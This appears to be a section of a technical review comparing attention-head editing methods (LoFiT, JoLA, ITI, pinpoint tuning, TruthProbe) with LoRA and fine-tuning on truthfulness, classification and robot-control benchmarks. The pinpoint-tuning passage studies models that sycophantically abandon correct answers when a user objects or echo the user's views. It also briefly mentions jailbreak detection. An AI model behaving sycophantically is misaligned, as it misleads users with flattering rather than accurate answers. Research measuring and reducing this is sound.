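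3. **Search $K$ and $\alpha$ together, and include no edit as an option.** *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used 8, 16, 32 or 48 heads and strengths of 5, 10, 15 or 20. In one Llama model, the best of these settings still brought no improvement, although the best probe was 78.5% accurate. If the best setting lies at the edge of the grid, extend the grid. For trained offsets, search $K$ together with the learning rate.
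4. **Choose the best target score within the harm limit.** If several settings are within a standard error of each other, take the one with the lowest KL divergence.
5. **Repeat the search with random heads.** Draw at least 20 sets with the same number of heads in each layer, compute or train their offsets in the same way, and tune their strength separately. *Gaze Heads* (2026) ran its control at every strength while redirecting a vision-language model to one panel of a picture strip. Random heads succeeded only about 4% to 15% of the time throughout, so stronger edits alone couldn't explain the result.
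6. **Reverse the offsets as a further check.** If the edit works through its direction, the reversed version should push the behavior the other way. If both versions improve the score, the cause is probably something else, such as a change in answer format.
7. **Run the chosen setting once on the test questions.** Report the target score, the unrelated ability and the full range of random-head results, using the prompt format in which the model will actually run.

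## Head edits compared with LoRA, ReFT and full fine-tuning

Anyone who can train offsets on a few heads can also train a LoRA, so head edits need some advantage over ordinary fine-tuning to be worth using. Studies conflict on whether they even perform as well. LoFiT roughly matches LoRA in experiments by Yin and colleagues but does much worse than LoRA in experiments by Lai and colleagues, whose own head-editing method, JoLA, outperforms both.

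### LoFiT against three PEFT methods

Yin and colleagues compared LoFiT, editing 10% of the heads, with LoRA, ReFT and RED. Their LoRA trained rank-8 updates to the query and value matrices in every layer, which takes 2 × 32 × 65,536 = 4.19 million parameters in Llama 2-7B. RED normally scales and shifts MLP outputs, but they found that it worked better on attention heads, so their version edits every head, without a selection step, by training a scaling vector and an offset for each.

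| Method | Numbers trained, Llama 2-7B | MC1 | MC2 | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Average, Llama 2-7B | Average, Gemma-7B | Average, Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 4.19 million | 52.6% | 71.5% | 75.0% | 91.1% | 72.6% | 77.1% | 75.1% |
| ReFT | 2.10 million | 48.6% | 68.8% | 77.2% | 87.6% | 70.5% | 70.5% | 73.8% |
| RED | 262,000 | 56.3% | 76.8% | 75.9% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 75.2% | 74.5% |
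| LoFiT | 12,000 | 56.3% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 75.6% |

LoFiT's average was 1.5 points above LoRA's in Llama 2-7B, half a point above it in Llama 2-13B and 1.2 points below it in Gemma-7B. The individual scores have standard errors of one to two points, so the two methods performed about equally, even though LoFiT leaves only about 1/340 as many trained parameters as LoRA in Llama 2-7B.

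ReFT's low averages come entirely from TruthfulQA. On MQuAKE and CLUTRR, ReFT and LoFiT both average 83.2% over the three models. For TruthfulQA, Yin and colleagues applied ReFT only at the first and last tokens of the input, while LoFiT's offsets act at every token, including those of the answer. This difference may have lowered ReFT's score more than the part of the model it edits did. Yin and colleagues also found ReFT very sensitive to its settings.

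LoFiT, which edits a tenth of the heads, averages 75.2% accuracy over the three models, while RED, which edits all of them, averages 74.7%. Selecting heads therefore preserved accuracy but didn't clearly improve it. When the Llama models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, RED scored about two points higher than LoFiT on True×Info.

LoFiT scored slightly lower than LoRA on four tasks more commonly used to test PEFT: SIQA (questions about social situations), ARC-Challenge (school science), BoolQ and SVAMP. It averaged 60.7% against LoRA's 62.0% in Llama 2-7B, and 69.1% against 70.4% in Llama 2-13B. The unedited models averaged 52.1% and 57.0%. Yin and colleagues suggest that these tasks draw on memorized knowledge, which larger updates may bring out better. But most of the gap in the smaller model comes from SVAMP, which has only 300 test problems, so the evidence for this explanation is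 weak.

LoFiT's final model keeps 12,288 learned parameters, but the selection stage also trains 131,072 scaling factors that are then discarded, for a total of 143,360. That total is 3.4% of LoRA's but 55% of RED's, so most of LoFiT's advantage over RED in parameter count disappears when the selection stage is included.

### How much data LoFiT needs

Yin and colleagues also varied the number of CLUTRR and MQuAKE training examples for Llama 2-7B. LoFiT did better than LoRA and RED with 100 or fewer examples, and the three methods were about equal with 300 to 1,000. This is consistent with smaller edits overfitting less, though each point on the curves averages only two runs.

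Such experiments use more labeled examples than the training set contains. In the main comparisons, Yin and colleagues chose learning rates with separate validation sets of 82 to 450 examples. For ARC-Challenge, they trained on 100 examples and validated on 299. A user with only 100 labeled examples would have to tune the method on some of them or guess the settings.

### LoFiT and JoLA with 200 examples

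Lai and colleagues compared the methods on 26 tasks, using 200 training examples per task. The table shows average accuracy on eight commonsense tests and on MMLU-Pro, and average BLEU on four writing tasks, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Llama, commonsense | Llama, MMLU-Pro | Llama, BLEU | Qwen, commonsense | Qwen, MMLU-Pro | Qwen, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
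| Zero-shot | 53.70% | 40.00% | 12.56 | 78.65% | 37.21% | 14.03 |
| LoRA | 66.58% | 42.07% | 13.27 | 78.28% | 46.22% | 19.46 |
| ReFT | 65.95% | 40.89% | 12.60 | 72.69% | 47.74% | 16.02 |
| LoFiT | 56.19% | 27.76% | 11.88 | 69.93% | 43.13% | 12.31 |
| JoLA | 70.55% | 47.00% | 17.07 | 82.40% | 51.57% | 24.00 |

JoLA came first in every column, and LoFiT came last among the four trained methods. On MMLU-Pro with Llama, LoFiT scored 14 points below LoRA.

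The results conflict with the earlier ones even on SIQA, ARC-Challenge and BoolQ, which both studies used, so different tasks can't be the main reason. Yin and colleagues found LoFiT within half a point of LoRA on all three in Llama 2-7B, while Lai and colleagues found it 7 to 13 points behind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The choice of models may matter more. Most of the original LoFiT experiments used base models, which can gain a lot just by learning to answer in the expected form. An instruction-tuned model has already been trained extensively to answer questions, so a poor edit has more existing ability to damage. But LoFiT has also improved newer models, including all three sizes of Qwen2.5 in *You Only Pass Once*.

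Tuning probably explains a good part of the gap, since LoFiT's scores here average five settings. One of the two learning rates was a tenth of the lowest that Yin and colleagues used to train offsets. A few settings that failed completely could also have pulled the average down. For example, three settings at 42% and two at 6% would average 27.6%, almost LoFiT's MMLU-Pro score with Llama. The results by subject suggest that something like this happened. LoFiT averaged only 7% on physics, where guessing among ten options would give 10%, yet it beat the unedited model on engineering, history and law.

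The averaging may also have favored JoLA. Lai and colleagues describe averaging only for the baselines, and their list of settings includes neither JoLA nor LoRA. If JoLA's scores come from one well-chosen setting, they aren't comparable with LoFiT's averages. Still, the averages are useful to someone who has 200 examples and none to spare for choosing settings, because a method that works only with the right settings is risky for them.

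Lai and colleagues tested Llama models with one, three and 70 billion parameters on six tasks. JoLA outscored LoRA on every task at each size, by 7 to 14 points in the largest model. It also outscored LoRA on two commonsense tests with training sets of 100 to 1,000 examples. Some of these leads are weak evidence of better reasoning, however. On WinoGrande, the unedited one-billion-parameter model scored about 2%. LoRA raised this to 29% and JoLA to 49%, which is only about what guessing would score on a test with two options.

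### One number per head with 10 to 100 examples

Attention Head Reweighting is a stronger test of whether tiny edits help when data is scarce, because Oikarinen and colleagues chose each method's settings by cross-validation within the training examples. They also repeated each test with ten different samples of examples. The baselines were rank-1 LoRA, AdaLoRA (which shifts rank toward the matrices that need it most) and IA3 (which rescales keys, values and MLP activations). In Llama-3.2-1B, LoRA trained 106,496 parameters, compared with 512 for Attention Head Reweighting.

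The table shows average accuracy over four models and six classification tasks.

| Method | 10 examples | 20 examples | 30 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 68.27% | 73.62% | 77.32% | 80.70% | 83.05% |
| AdaLoRA | 71.22% | 75.55% | 77.47% | 80.03% | 82.70% |
| IA3 | 67.88% | 73.14% | 77.83% | 79.81% | 81.27% |
| Attention Head Reweighting | 74.95% | 77.69% | 79.83% | 81.34% | 82.68% |

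The head edits' lead over the best baseline shrinks from 3.7 points with ten examples to 0.6 with 50, and with 100 examples LoRA is slightly ahead. The lead with ten examples comes mostly from detecting phishing links, toxic comments and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Also with ten examples, LoRA is better at sorting news articles by topic (78.2% against 76.5%), and AdaLoRA is better at recognizing emotions in tweets (52.5% against 50.3%).

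On toxic comments, Attention Head Reweighting reached 72.8% with ten examples, compared with 56.9% for LoRA. With 100 examples, it rose to just 74.7%, and LoRA overtook it at 75.9%. The method only reweights existing heads, so a few examples can be enough to find the right weights, but more examples can't give the heads new abilities.

Attention Head Reweighting also did less damage to performance on other tasks. When Oikarinen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on ten phishing examples, all three baselines made the model worse at phishing detection and at three other classification tasks. With 30 examples, most of the baselines improved phishing detection but still reduced accuracy on the other tasks, while Attention Head Reweighting slightly improved it. Full fine-tuning did considerably worse than the PEFT methods on the datasets where they tried it, though they give no figures.

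### Pinpoint tuning against full fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues trained on the same conversations with full fine-tuning and with pinpoint tuning, which updates only the weights of heads linked to sycophancy. The next table shows their results for Llama 2-13B-Chat. The first score is the share of correct answers for which the model does not say it made a mistake, and the second is the share that it keeps after the user objects. StrategyQA (multi-step yes-no questions) and GSM8K measure general ability.

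| Training | Admits no mistake | Keeps correct answer | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 18.9% | 64.2% | 33.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 61.6% | 84.1% | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| LoRA on the whole network | 70.0% | 79.7% | 66.0% | 37.9% |
| Weights of 64 selected heads | 71.9% | 86.7% | 65.3% | 35.5% |
| LoRA on the 64 selected heads | 86.3% | 86.2% | 66.7% | 36.9% |
| Weights of 64 random heads | 60.1% | 74.1% | – | – |

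Pinpoint tuning reduced sycophancy more than full fine-tuning did, without the loss in math that full fine-tuning caused. Results were broadly the same in the other three models. In Llama 2-70B, full fine-tuning cut the share of programming problems solved from 37.8% to 8.9%, while pinpoint tuning lowered it only to 36.6%.

Some of the damage from full fine-tuning may be to answer format. Mistral-7B's score on StrategyQA fell from 65.8% to 8.2%, far below the 50% that guessing would give on yes-no questions. The model must usually have failed to give a usable answer, so the score doesn't show how much reasoning ability it lost.

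LoRA is a more informative comparison because it also preserved general ability, but without selecting any heads. It scored slightly higher than pinpoint tuning on both general tests but did worse on both measures of sycophancy. This suggests that much of pinpoint tuning's advantage on general ability comes from avoiding full fine-tuning, and that selecting heads mainly helps with the target behavior. When LoRA was applied to the selected heads, the model kept 86% of its correct answers when challenged, 14 percentage points more than when the heads' full weights were trained.

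Across five draws, random heads again achieved most of the selected heads' gain (84% on the first measure and 81% on the second). But the first score had a standard deviation of seven points between draws, so choosing heads at random made the outcome less predictable.

The effects of full fine-tuning and pinpoint tuning transferred only slightly to survey questions on which a sycophantic model tends to repeat the user's opinion. Chen and colleagues found that the share of answers matching the user's view fell from 83.5% to 80.7% after full fine-tuning and to 81.3% after pinpoint tuning.

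### Selected heads in a robot controller

In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025), Mitra, Luo and colleagues applied the idea to models that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They gave 20 demonstrations of a task, such as placing a marker in a mug, to two such models, π0 and π0.5. To rank a head, they took each moment in a demonstration, found the moments in other demonstrations where the head's output was most similar, and averaged the robot's actions at those moments. The closer this average was to the actual action, the higher the head ranked.

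They then used LoRA to train the 20 best of 144 heads, along with the model's MLP layers. Over five tasks with 40 trials each, π0 trained this way succeeded in 69.5% of trials, compared with 53.0% after standard LoRA. For π0.5 the figures were 68.5% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results don't isolate the effect of selecting heads. The standard version also trained the vision encoder, which processes images, while the new method left it frozen. When Mitra and colleagues trained only the selected heads' queries, the robot placed the marker in 10% of trials, no better than without training. Training the MLP layers as well raised this to 80%.

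Two other tests suggest that the choice of heads still matters. With the vision encoder frozen, training all 144 heads gave 45% success on the marker task, while training the best 20 gave 72.5%. When Mitra and colleagues ranked heads by how much adding noise to them hurt performance, the robot succeeded in only 15% of trials. That is surprisingly poor for a causal score, though it comes from a single task.

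The ranking was fairly stable. Different samples of demonstrations of the same task gave sets of 20 heads that overlapped by 54% to 82%, compared with about 14% by chance. Between different tasks, the overlap ranged from 5% to 74%. Placing a marker in a mug and placing a cube in a bowl had the highest overlap, about as much as two samples of the same task. Tasks that need similar movements therefore seem to share heads.

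Mitra and colleagues tested random heads only in a classifier, in which 20 heads vote on whether a recording shows the target task. The best 20 heads were 86.75% accurate, random heads 82.5% and the worst 20 heads 81.25%. Information about the task is evidently spread across most heads, but this doesn't show that random heads would work as well for controlling the robot. The researchers didn't fine-tune random heads, which would have been the most useful control experiment.

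### LoRA on selected heads and image tokens

*Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues, 2025) presents Image-LoRA, which trains only the value matrices of selected heads and applies the change only at image tokens. To choose the heads, it attaches a rank-1 LoRA to each one and measures how strongly the training loss responds. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it selects 28 of the 112 key-value heads, each of which is shared by a group of query heads. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned random heads.

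The Image-LoRA paper tested the model on finding the right button or menu in a screenshot, and changed the image size to vary the number of image tokens. With five image tokens per text token, Image-LoRA scored 37.4% and standard LoRA 37.2%. With two, Image-LoRA scored 18.2% and standard LoRA 20.5%, and the gap at that ratio was four points in the 72-billion-parameter version. Image-LoRA acts only on image tokens, so it has fewer tokens to act on when the image is smaller.

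The unedited 7B model scored 13.9%, averaged over four image sizes. Editing the selected heads raised the score to 27.8%, compared with 25.4% for random heads and 27.2% for all 112 heads. Random heads therefore gave 83% of the gain from selected heads, close to the figures for pinpoint tuning and LoFiT. Heads chosen because their attention best matched the target area did worse than random ones, at 23.8%.

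Image-LoRA is guaranteed to preserve text-only ability because it edits only image tokens, so it does nothing when the input contains no image. After training on screenshots, the model solved exactly as many GSM8K problems as before. With standard LoRA, it solved ten fewer of the 1,319, a difference too small to show real harm. An ordinary LoFiT offset doesn't provide this guarantee because it isn't restricted to image tokens.

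### Why few parameters don't guarantee cheap training

Training an offset still requires running the model on every example and carrying the gradient back from the output to the edited layer. As a rule of thumb, training a model with $N$ parameters takes about $6N$ operations per token: $2N$ to run it forward, $2N$ to carry the gradient back through the layers and $2N$ to compute the weight updates. Freezing the weights saves almost all of the last $2N$, or about a third of the total. The saving is nearly the same whether the edit contains 12,000 numbers or four million.

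In the robot experiments, the selected-head method trained 96% fewer parameters than standard LoRA but took only 14% to 21% less time. Image-LoRA reduced the computation for training the adapter itself from 76.5 billion to 15.9 billion operations per example at the largest image size. These figures exclude the frozen model, which needs roughly 70 trillion operations for one forward pass on such an example, so the saving is less than 0.1% of that.

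Training fewer parameters also saves memory, because the AdamW optimizer stores two extra values for each one. At 32-bit precision, these values take up about 54 gigabytes for full fine-tuning of Llama 2-7B, 34 megabytes for the LoRA that Yin and colleagues used, and 0.1 megabytes for LoFiT's offsets. LoRA therefore already saves nearly as much optimizer memory as LoFiT does.

Choosing the heads also takes computation, such as LoFiT's first training stage or the many runs that path patching needs. Lai and colleagues report that even JoLA, which has no separate selection stage, took up to two hours on a high-end GPU for most tasks with only 200 examples.

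### Why a small edit can change a lot

How much an edit changes a model depends on the size and direction of the change, and on how later layers respond. Changing just two scalars, one per head, can affect accuracy. Oikarinen and colleagues found two heads in Llama-3.2-1B that their method strengthened on every task. Setting both scalars to −1, which removes the heads, lowered average accuracy on four tasks from 70.7% to 66.8%. Doubling the heads' contributions instead raised it to 71.7%.

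Training can keep an update to millions of weights from having much effect on unrelated text. Pinpoint tuning changed 67 million weights in Llama 2-7B-Chat, with a KL divergence of 0.004 on ordinary web text. Full fine-tuning changed all 6.7 billion weights, with a KL divergence of 0.05. ITI's offsets on 48 heads of LLaMA-7B contain only 6,144 numbers but had a KL divergence of 0.40. The smallest edit had the largest divergence, though the ratios are rough because the models and training goals differ.

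### When a head edit is the better choice

Head edits are best suited to classification tasks with fewer than about 50 labeled examples, where one scalar per head beat the alternatives on average, and for which the model probably already has useful heads. With 100 to 300 examples, JoLA, LoFiT and LoRA are all worth trying and comparing with the unedited model, since a poorly tuned edit can do worse than no edit. With more data, LoRA is the safer default because its accuracy is at least as good in most comparisons and it can learn things that no existing head computes.

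Head edits also make sense when someone needs many versions of one model. At 32-bit precision, LoFiT's offsets for Llama 2-7B take up 49 kilobytes, compared with 17 megabytes for the corresponding LoRA. This difference hardly matters for a single version, but a thousand personalized versions would need 49 megabytes with LoFiT and 17 gigabytes with LoRA.

Selecting heads can help change one behavior while leaving the rest of the model intact, even when the edit itself is large. The sycophancy results favor LoRA on selected heads over full fine-tuning, but LoRA on the whole network also produced gains and should be included in the comparison. With any of these methods, the model's other abilities must be tested to show that an edit is safe, because the number of trained parameters doesn't establish this.

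## What the truthfulness results show

A model's TruthfulQA score can rise when it assigns more probability to the benchmark's listed true answers, writes more true statements of its own, or declines to answer more often. Declining is better than stating a falsehood, but a model can decline without knowing anything about the question.

Truthfulness in written answers and multiple-choice accuracy don't always improve together. As a baseline for ITI, Li and colleagues trained all of LLaMA-7B's weights on true and false answers to about 40 questions. The share of its written answers that were truthful rose from 31.6% to 47.1%, but multiple-choice accuracy fell from 25.7% to 24.2%. The share that were informative also fell, from about 97% to 77%, so the model probably achieved much of the apparent gain by giving fewer informative answers.

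### How much of the gain comes from true statements

Yin and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge whether written answers from LoFiT and four alternatives were true and informative. For truth, they gave GPT-4 each answer along with the benchmark's true and false reference answers. For informativeness, GPT-4 scored each answer from 0 to 1 without considering correctness, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as informative.

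The last column below is derived from the truthful and uninformative shares. If 67.2% of answers are truthful and 12.5% are uninformative, at least 54.7% must be both truthful and informative, even if every uninformative answer is truthful.

| Model and method | Truthful | Informative | True×Info | Truthful and informative, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, no edit | 35.7% | 92.7% | 33.1% | 28.4% |
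| Llama 2-7B, ITI | 52.3% | 81.4% | 42.6% | 33.7% |
| Llama 2-7B, LoRA | 64.3% | 88.0% | 56.6% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2-7B, RED | 66.5% | 91.4% | 60.8% | 57.9% |
| Llama 2-7B, LoFiT | 67.2% | 87.5% | 58.9% | 54.7% |
| Llama 2-13B, no edit | 38.6% | 93.9% | 36.3% | 32.5% |
| Llama 2-13B, ITI | 46.9% | 78.5% | 36.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 2-13B, LoRA | 67.2% | 90.5% | 60.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 2-13B, RED | 67.0% | 94.6% | 63.4% | 61.6% |
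| Llama 2-13B, LoFiT | 67.5% | 90.7% | 61.2% | 58.2% |

The minimum is probably close to the real figure, because "I have no comment" is among the true reference answers for many questions. On that assumption, ITI gave users of the 7B model only about five more useful answers per hundred questions, although the truthful share rose by almost 17 points. It gave users of the 13B model about seven fewer. LoFiT's gain remains much larger, at about 26 more useful answers per hundred questions in both models.

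LoRA and RED don't select heads, but they gained about as much as LoFiT. This fits the earlier evidence that most of LoFiT's lead over ITI comes from training.

The judge's prompt includes reference answers, so the judge may favor methods that learned to imitate their wording. The informativeness prompt also gives contradictory instructions on when to accept "I have no comment", though its scored examples make the intended rule fairly clear. For ITI, Li and colleagues checked their own automatic judge by reading LLaMA-7B's answers without knowing which version wrote them. The judge slightly overrated truthfulness and underrated informativeness, but it didn't favor either version.

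The sample answers also include fluent mistakes that the unedited model didn't make. When asked for the largest living animal species that eats only plants, Llama 2-13B correctly named the elephant. With ITI, it named the blue whale, which eats krill. The LoRA version replied, "There are no such species." The LoFiT version named both the African and the Asian elephant, which is close, but the African bush elephant is the largest.

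The LoRA reply resembles many of TruthfulQA's true answers, which deny a popular belief. ITI produced a similar denial in Llama 2-7B. When asked why snakes stretch out near other animals, the edited model said they don't, but the reference answer is that they do it for warmth. These are only a few published samples, so they don't show how often an edit teaches a model to reject a question's premise.

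### Results on other question sets

A more truthful model should also do better on questions from other sources. Li and colleagues tested this after fitting their edits on TruthfulQA, as did Yin and colleagues. Two of the other sources were Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches, and TriviaQA, which contains questions and answers collected by trivia enthusiasts. For each question in these two datasets, Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to write a plausible false answer, and the model scored a point if it gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one.

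| Model and edit | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, no edit | 46.6% | 89.6% | 35.7% |
| LLaMA-7B, ITI | 51.3% | 91.1% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat, no edit | 62.9% | 76.5% | 40.3% |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat, ITI | 60.6% | 72.7% | 37.3% |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat, RED | 63.3% | 74.9% | 35.4% |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat, LoRA | 62.0% | 73.5% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat, LoFiT | 64.4% | 76.7% | 40.5% |

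ITI improved all three scores in LLaMA-7B and lowered all three in Llama 2-7B-Chat. The most obvious difference is that LLaMA-7B is a base model, while Llama 2-7B-Chat was already tuned for chat and so had less room to improve from an edit that mainly encourages serious answers.

The unedited scores suggest that something else differs too. Yin and colleagues used the question sets that Li and colleagues had published, yet the newer model scores 13 points lower on TriviaQA and 16 points higher on Natural Questions. Chat training can change the probabilities a model assigns to different phrasings, and so could small differences in the prompt. Running ITI on both models with identical prompts would distinguish between these explanations.

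On Natural Questions, ITI also brought LLaMA-7B only slightly above chance. Guessing between the two candidate answers would give 50%, and the model went from below that to about one point above it. GPT-4 wrote all the false answers, so a slight shift away from GPT-4's style could produce this gain without making the model more truthful.

LoFiT's scores rose by at most 1.5 points on these sets, while its MC1 accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 21. The edit did no visible harm on the other sets, but the large gain on TruthfulQA barely carried over to them. This may be partly because they test knowledge more than resistance to misconceptions. An offset can't supply a fact the model never learned, and the format doesn't allow "I don't know" as an answer. None of these three tests requires the model to write its own answer, so they don't show whether the edits produce more true statements on other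 subjects.

### Criticism of TruthfulQA

Some multiple-choice questions in TruthfulQA are easy to answer without knowing the facts. If two options mean the same thing, both must be wrong, because only one option can be correct. For example, a question about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" has one option about smoking weed and another about smoking marijuana, which rules out both. In a sample of 256 MC1 questions, always choosing the option least like the others gives 73% accuracy, compared with 22% for guessing.

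The unedited models in the ITI and LoFiT papers couldn't use this trick because they were never given the options together. But edits learned from the answers could still exploit differences in wording, and Namjoo and colleagues found that classifiers do.

Logistic classifiers were trained on TruthfulQA using the frozen representations of nine language models, much as ITI trains its probes on head outputs. They were then tested on 131 new answer pairs with the usual style reversed, so the false answer was longer and contained negation and hedging, while the true answer was a bare positive statement. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B picked the true answer in only 26.7% of these pairs, compared with 63.4% on 131 ordinary questions.

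Namjoo and colleagues also made a cleaned version of TruthfulQA, keeping 476 of the 790 pairs after removing those whose wording most strongly hinted at the correct answer. Training on the cleaned set raised the same classifier's accuracy on the reversed pairs to 45.0%, compared with 24.2% for training on a random set of 476 pairs. Five of the nine classifiers improved by at least ten percentage points, though the Llama classifier still did worse than guessing.

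ITI and LoFiT learn from the same kind of answers, so they could pick up the same cues. If ITI's ranking of heads changed substantially on the cleaned set, some of the heads it selected would probably be responding to style. Retraining LoFiT on that set would test whether its offsets also depend on style.

Namjoo and colleagues cite a higher figure for shortcuts from work by Chandak and colleagues, in which a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B reached 83% on the newer two-choice TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. But some of that accuracy could come from legitimate knowledge, since a model can recognize "the Earth is flat" as false without a question. *BenchMarker* (2026) makes a related distinction, counting a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer from those options doesn't match the real one.

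The labels have problems too. *HalluLens* (2025) warns of wrong or outdated reference answers. In the same sample of 256 questions, 19, such as whether more than 20% of Americans have passports, depend on a date that the question doesn't give. One of TruthfulQA's creators has acknowledged some mistakes but disputes that there are many. Such errors affect a model's score both before and after an edit, so they matter less for measuring a gain than for judging how truthful the model is overall. An edit trained on these labels can also learn their errors.

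TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so newer models may have seen its questions and answers during training. Namjoo and colleagues compared 14 open models and couldn't fully separate the effects of this exposure from real ability. Comparing a model with its own edited version only partly solves the problem, because the edit could make the model more likely to repeat memorized answers.

### Newer models and other benchmarks

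Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, tried to make newer models stick to the facts in a passage or image. Their method, TruthProbe, trains a probe for each head on true and false answers, then scales up the output of heads with accurate probes. In most of their tests, the multiplier is one plus a constant $\lambda$ times the difference between the probe's accuracy and its layer's average. With $\lambda=6$, a head whose probe is five percentage points more accurate than average has its output multiplied by 1.3.

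TruthProbe may be rescaling slices of the vector that attention adds to the residual stream, rather than individual heads. According to the paper's appendix, Choi and colleagues took the activations after the output projection and cut them into equal blocks, one per head. The output projection mixes the heads, so if the code follows this description, each block contains contributions from every head in the layer.

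TruthProbe was tested on HaluEval, where a model reads a passage, a question and an answer, then judges whether the answer is hallucinated (made up or contrary to the passage). About half the answers are hallucinated, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy without TruthProbe | Accuracy with TruthProbe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.6% | 48.9% |
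| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 41.3% | 50.4% |

All three models improved, but none did clearly better than guessing. Qwen3-8B's precision and recall imply that it gave the positive label to about 29% of answers before the edit and 74% afterward, and that only about half of those positive labels were right. Most of its improvement could therefore come from giving the positive label more often. However, Qwen2.5-7B reached 58.9% when Choi and colleagues trained the probes on 2,920 examples instead of 292.

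HaluEval also has a much worse wording problem than TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues report that its hallucinated answers average 11.2 words, while its accurate answers average 2.3. A rule based only on length can classify over 90% of the answers correctly. A probe trained on them could therefore score well by detecting length, and TruthProbe would then strengthen whatever carries information about length.

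The image results don't have this problem, but the newest models improved little. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct went from 88.59% to 88.63% and InternVL3-9B from 90.49% to 90.58%. On CHAIR, the share of sentences in image descriptions that mention an object not in the picture fell from 17.4% to 15.6% for InternVL3-9B but rose from 9.4% to 9.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. It fell more for an older model, LLaVA-1.5, from 23.0% to 17.4%.

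Random multipliers made two older models slightly worse on POPE, which Choi and colleagues take as evidence that the probe scores matter. But the random multipliers ranged from 0 to 2, while TruthProbe's ranged from 1 to at most 1.3. The random version disturbed the models much more, so the comparison doesn't show that the choice of heads caused the difference.

Studies that look for signs of hallucination in attention itself don't find one consistent set of heads either. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) used attention patterns to predict wrong answers, and no head was selected as a predictor on all four datasets. The selection method tends to keep only one of several heads with similar information, which would reduce the overlap, but the result is still evidence against a single "hallucination head". The paper also found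 no head shared by all three model families, though head numbers don't correspond between separately trained models anyway.

*ART* (2026) chooses heads by the shape of their attention instead of by a truth probe. It finds heads in a model's first layers that spread their attention almost evenly, and replaces their attention patterns with ones that focus on nearby tokens. The paper reports that this makes answers more truthful without training. Choi and colleagues found that the units least related to truth were mostly in early layers, so if both results hold, editing a unit may help even when its probe accuracy is low.

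Ordinary fine-tuning can also change how much individual heads contribute to hallucination. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) knocked out heads one at a time before and after training a LoRA for truthfulness. After training, the heads that had promoted hallucinations had less influence, and those that had promoted truthful answers had more. This supports the idea that the heads play a causal role, but it doesn't show that editing them directly would work as well as the LoRA.

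### Where the early figures stand

ITI is best known for doubling Alpaca's True×Info score, but that result covers only one 2023 model. The share of truthful answers rose only about half as much in Llama 2-13B as in LLaMA-7B and Llama 2-7B. When Choi and colleagues retested ITI on Llama 2-7B-Chat with GPT-5.1 as the judge, the average truthfulness rating rose only from 56.4% to 57.6%, while informativeness rose from 25.6% to 27.8%. In the IDEEA experiments, ITI lowered the same chat model's True×Info score, and Zhan and colleagues found that it lowered MC1 in two newer models.

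These gains aren't directly comparable, because the judges and prompts differ. The GPT-5.1 figures are also average ratings rather than shares of answers, and GPT-5.1 assigned the ratings without seeing any reference answers. Only comparisons within a study are good evidence of an edit's effect.

LoFiT's gain on written answers is larger and remains after the check for evasive answers, so it is the stronger evidence that editing heads can produce more true statements. But it was measured on two Llama 2 base models, and the later tests of LoFiT on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 covered other tasks. TruthfulQA also leaves less room to measure improvement than it did in 2023, since current models approach human accuracy on its two-choice version. A convincing new test would use questions with balanced wording, have people check the written answers, and count refusals separately.
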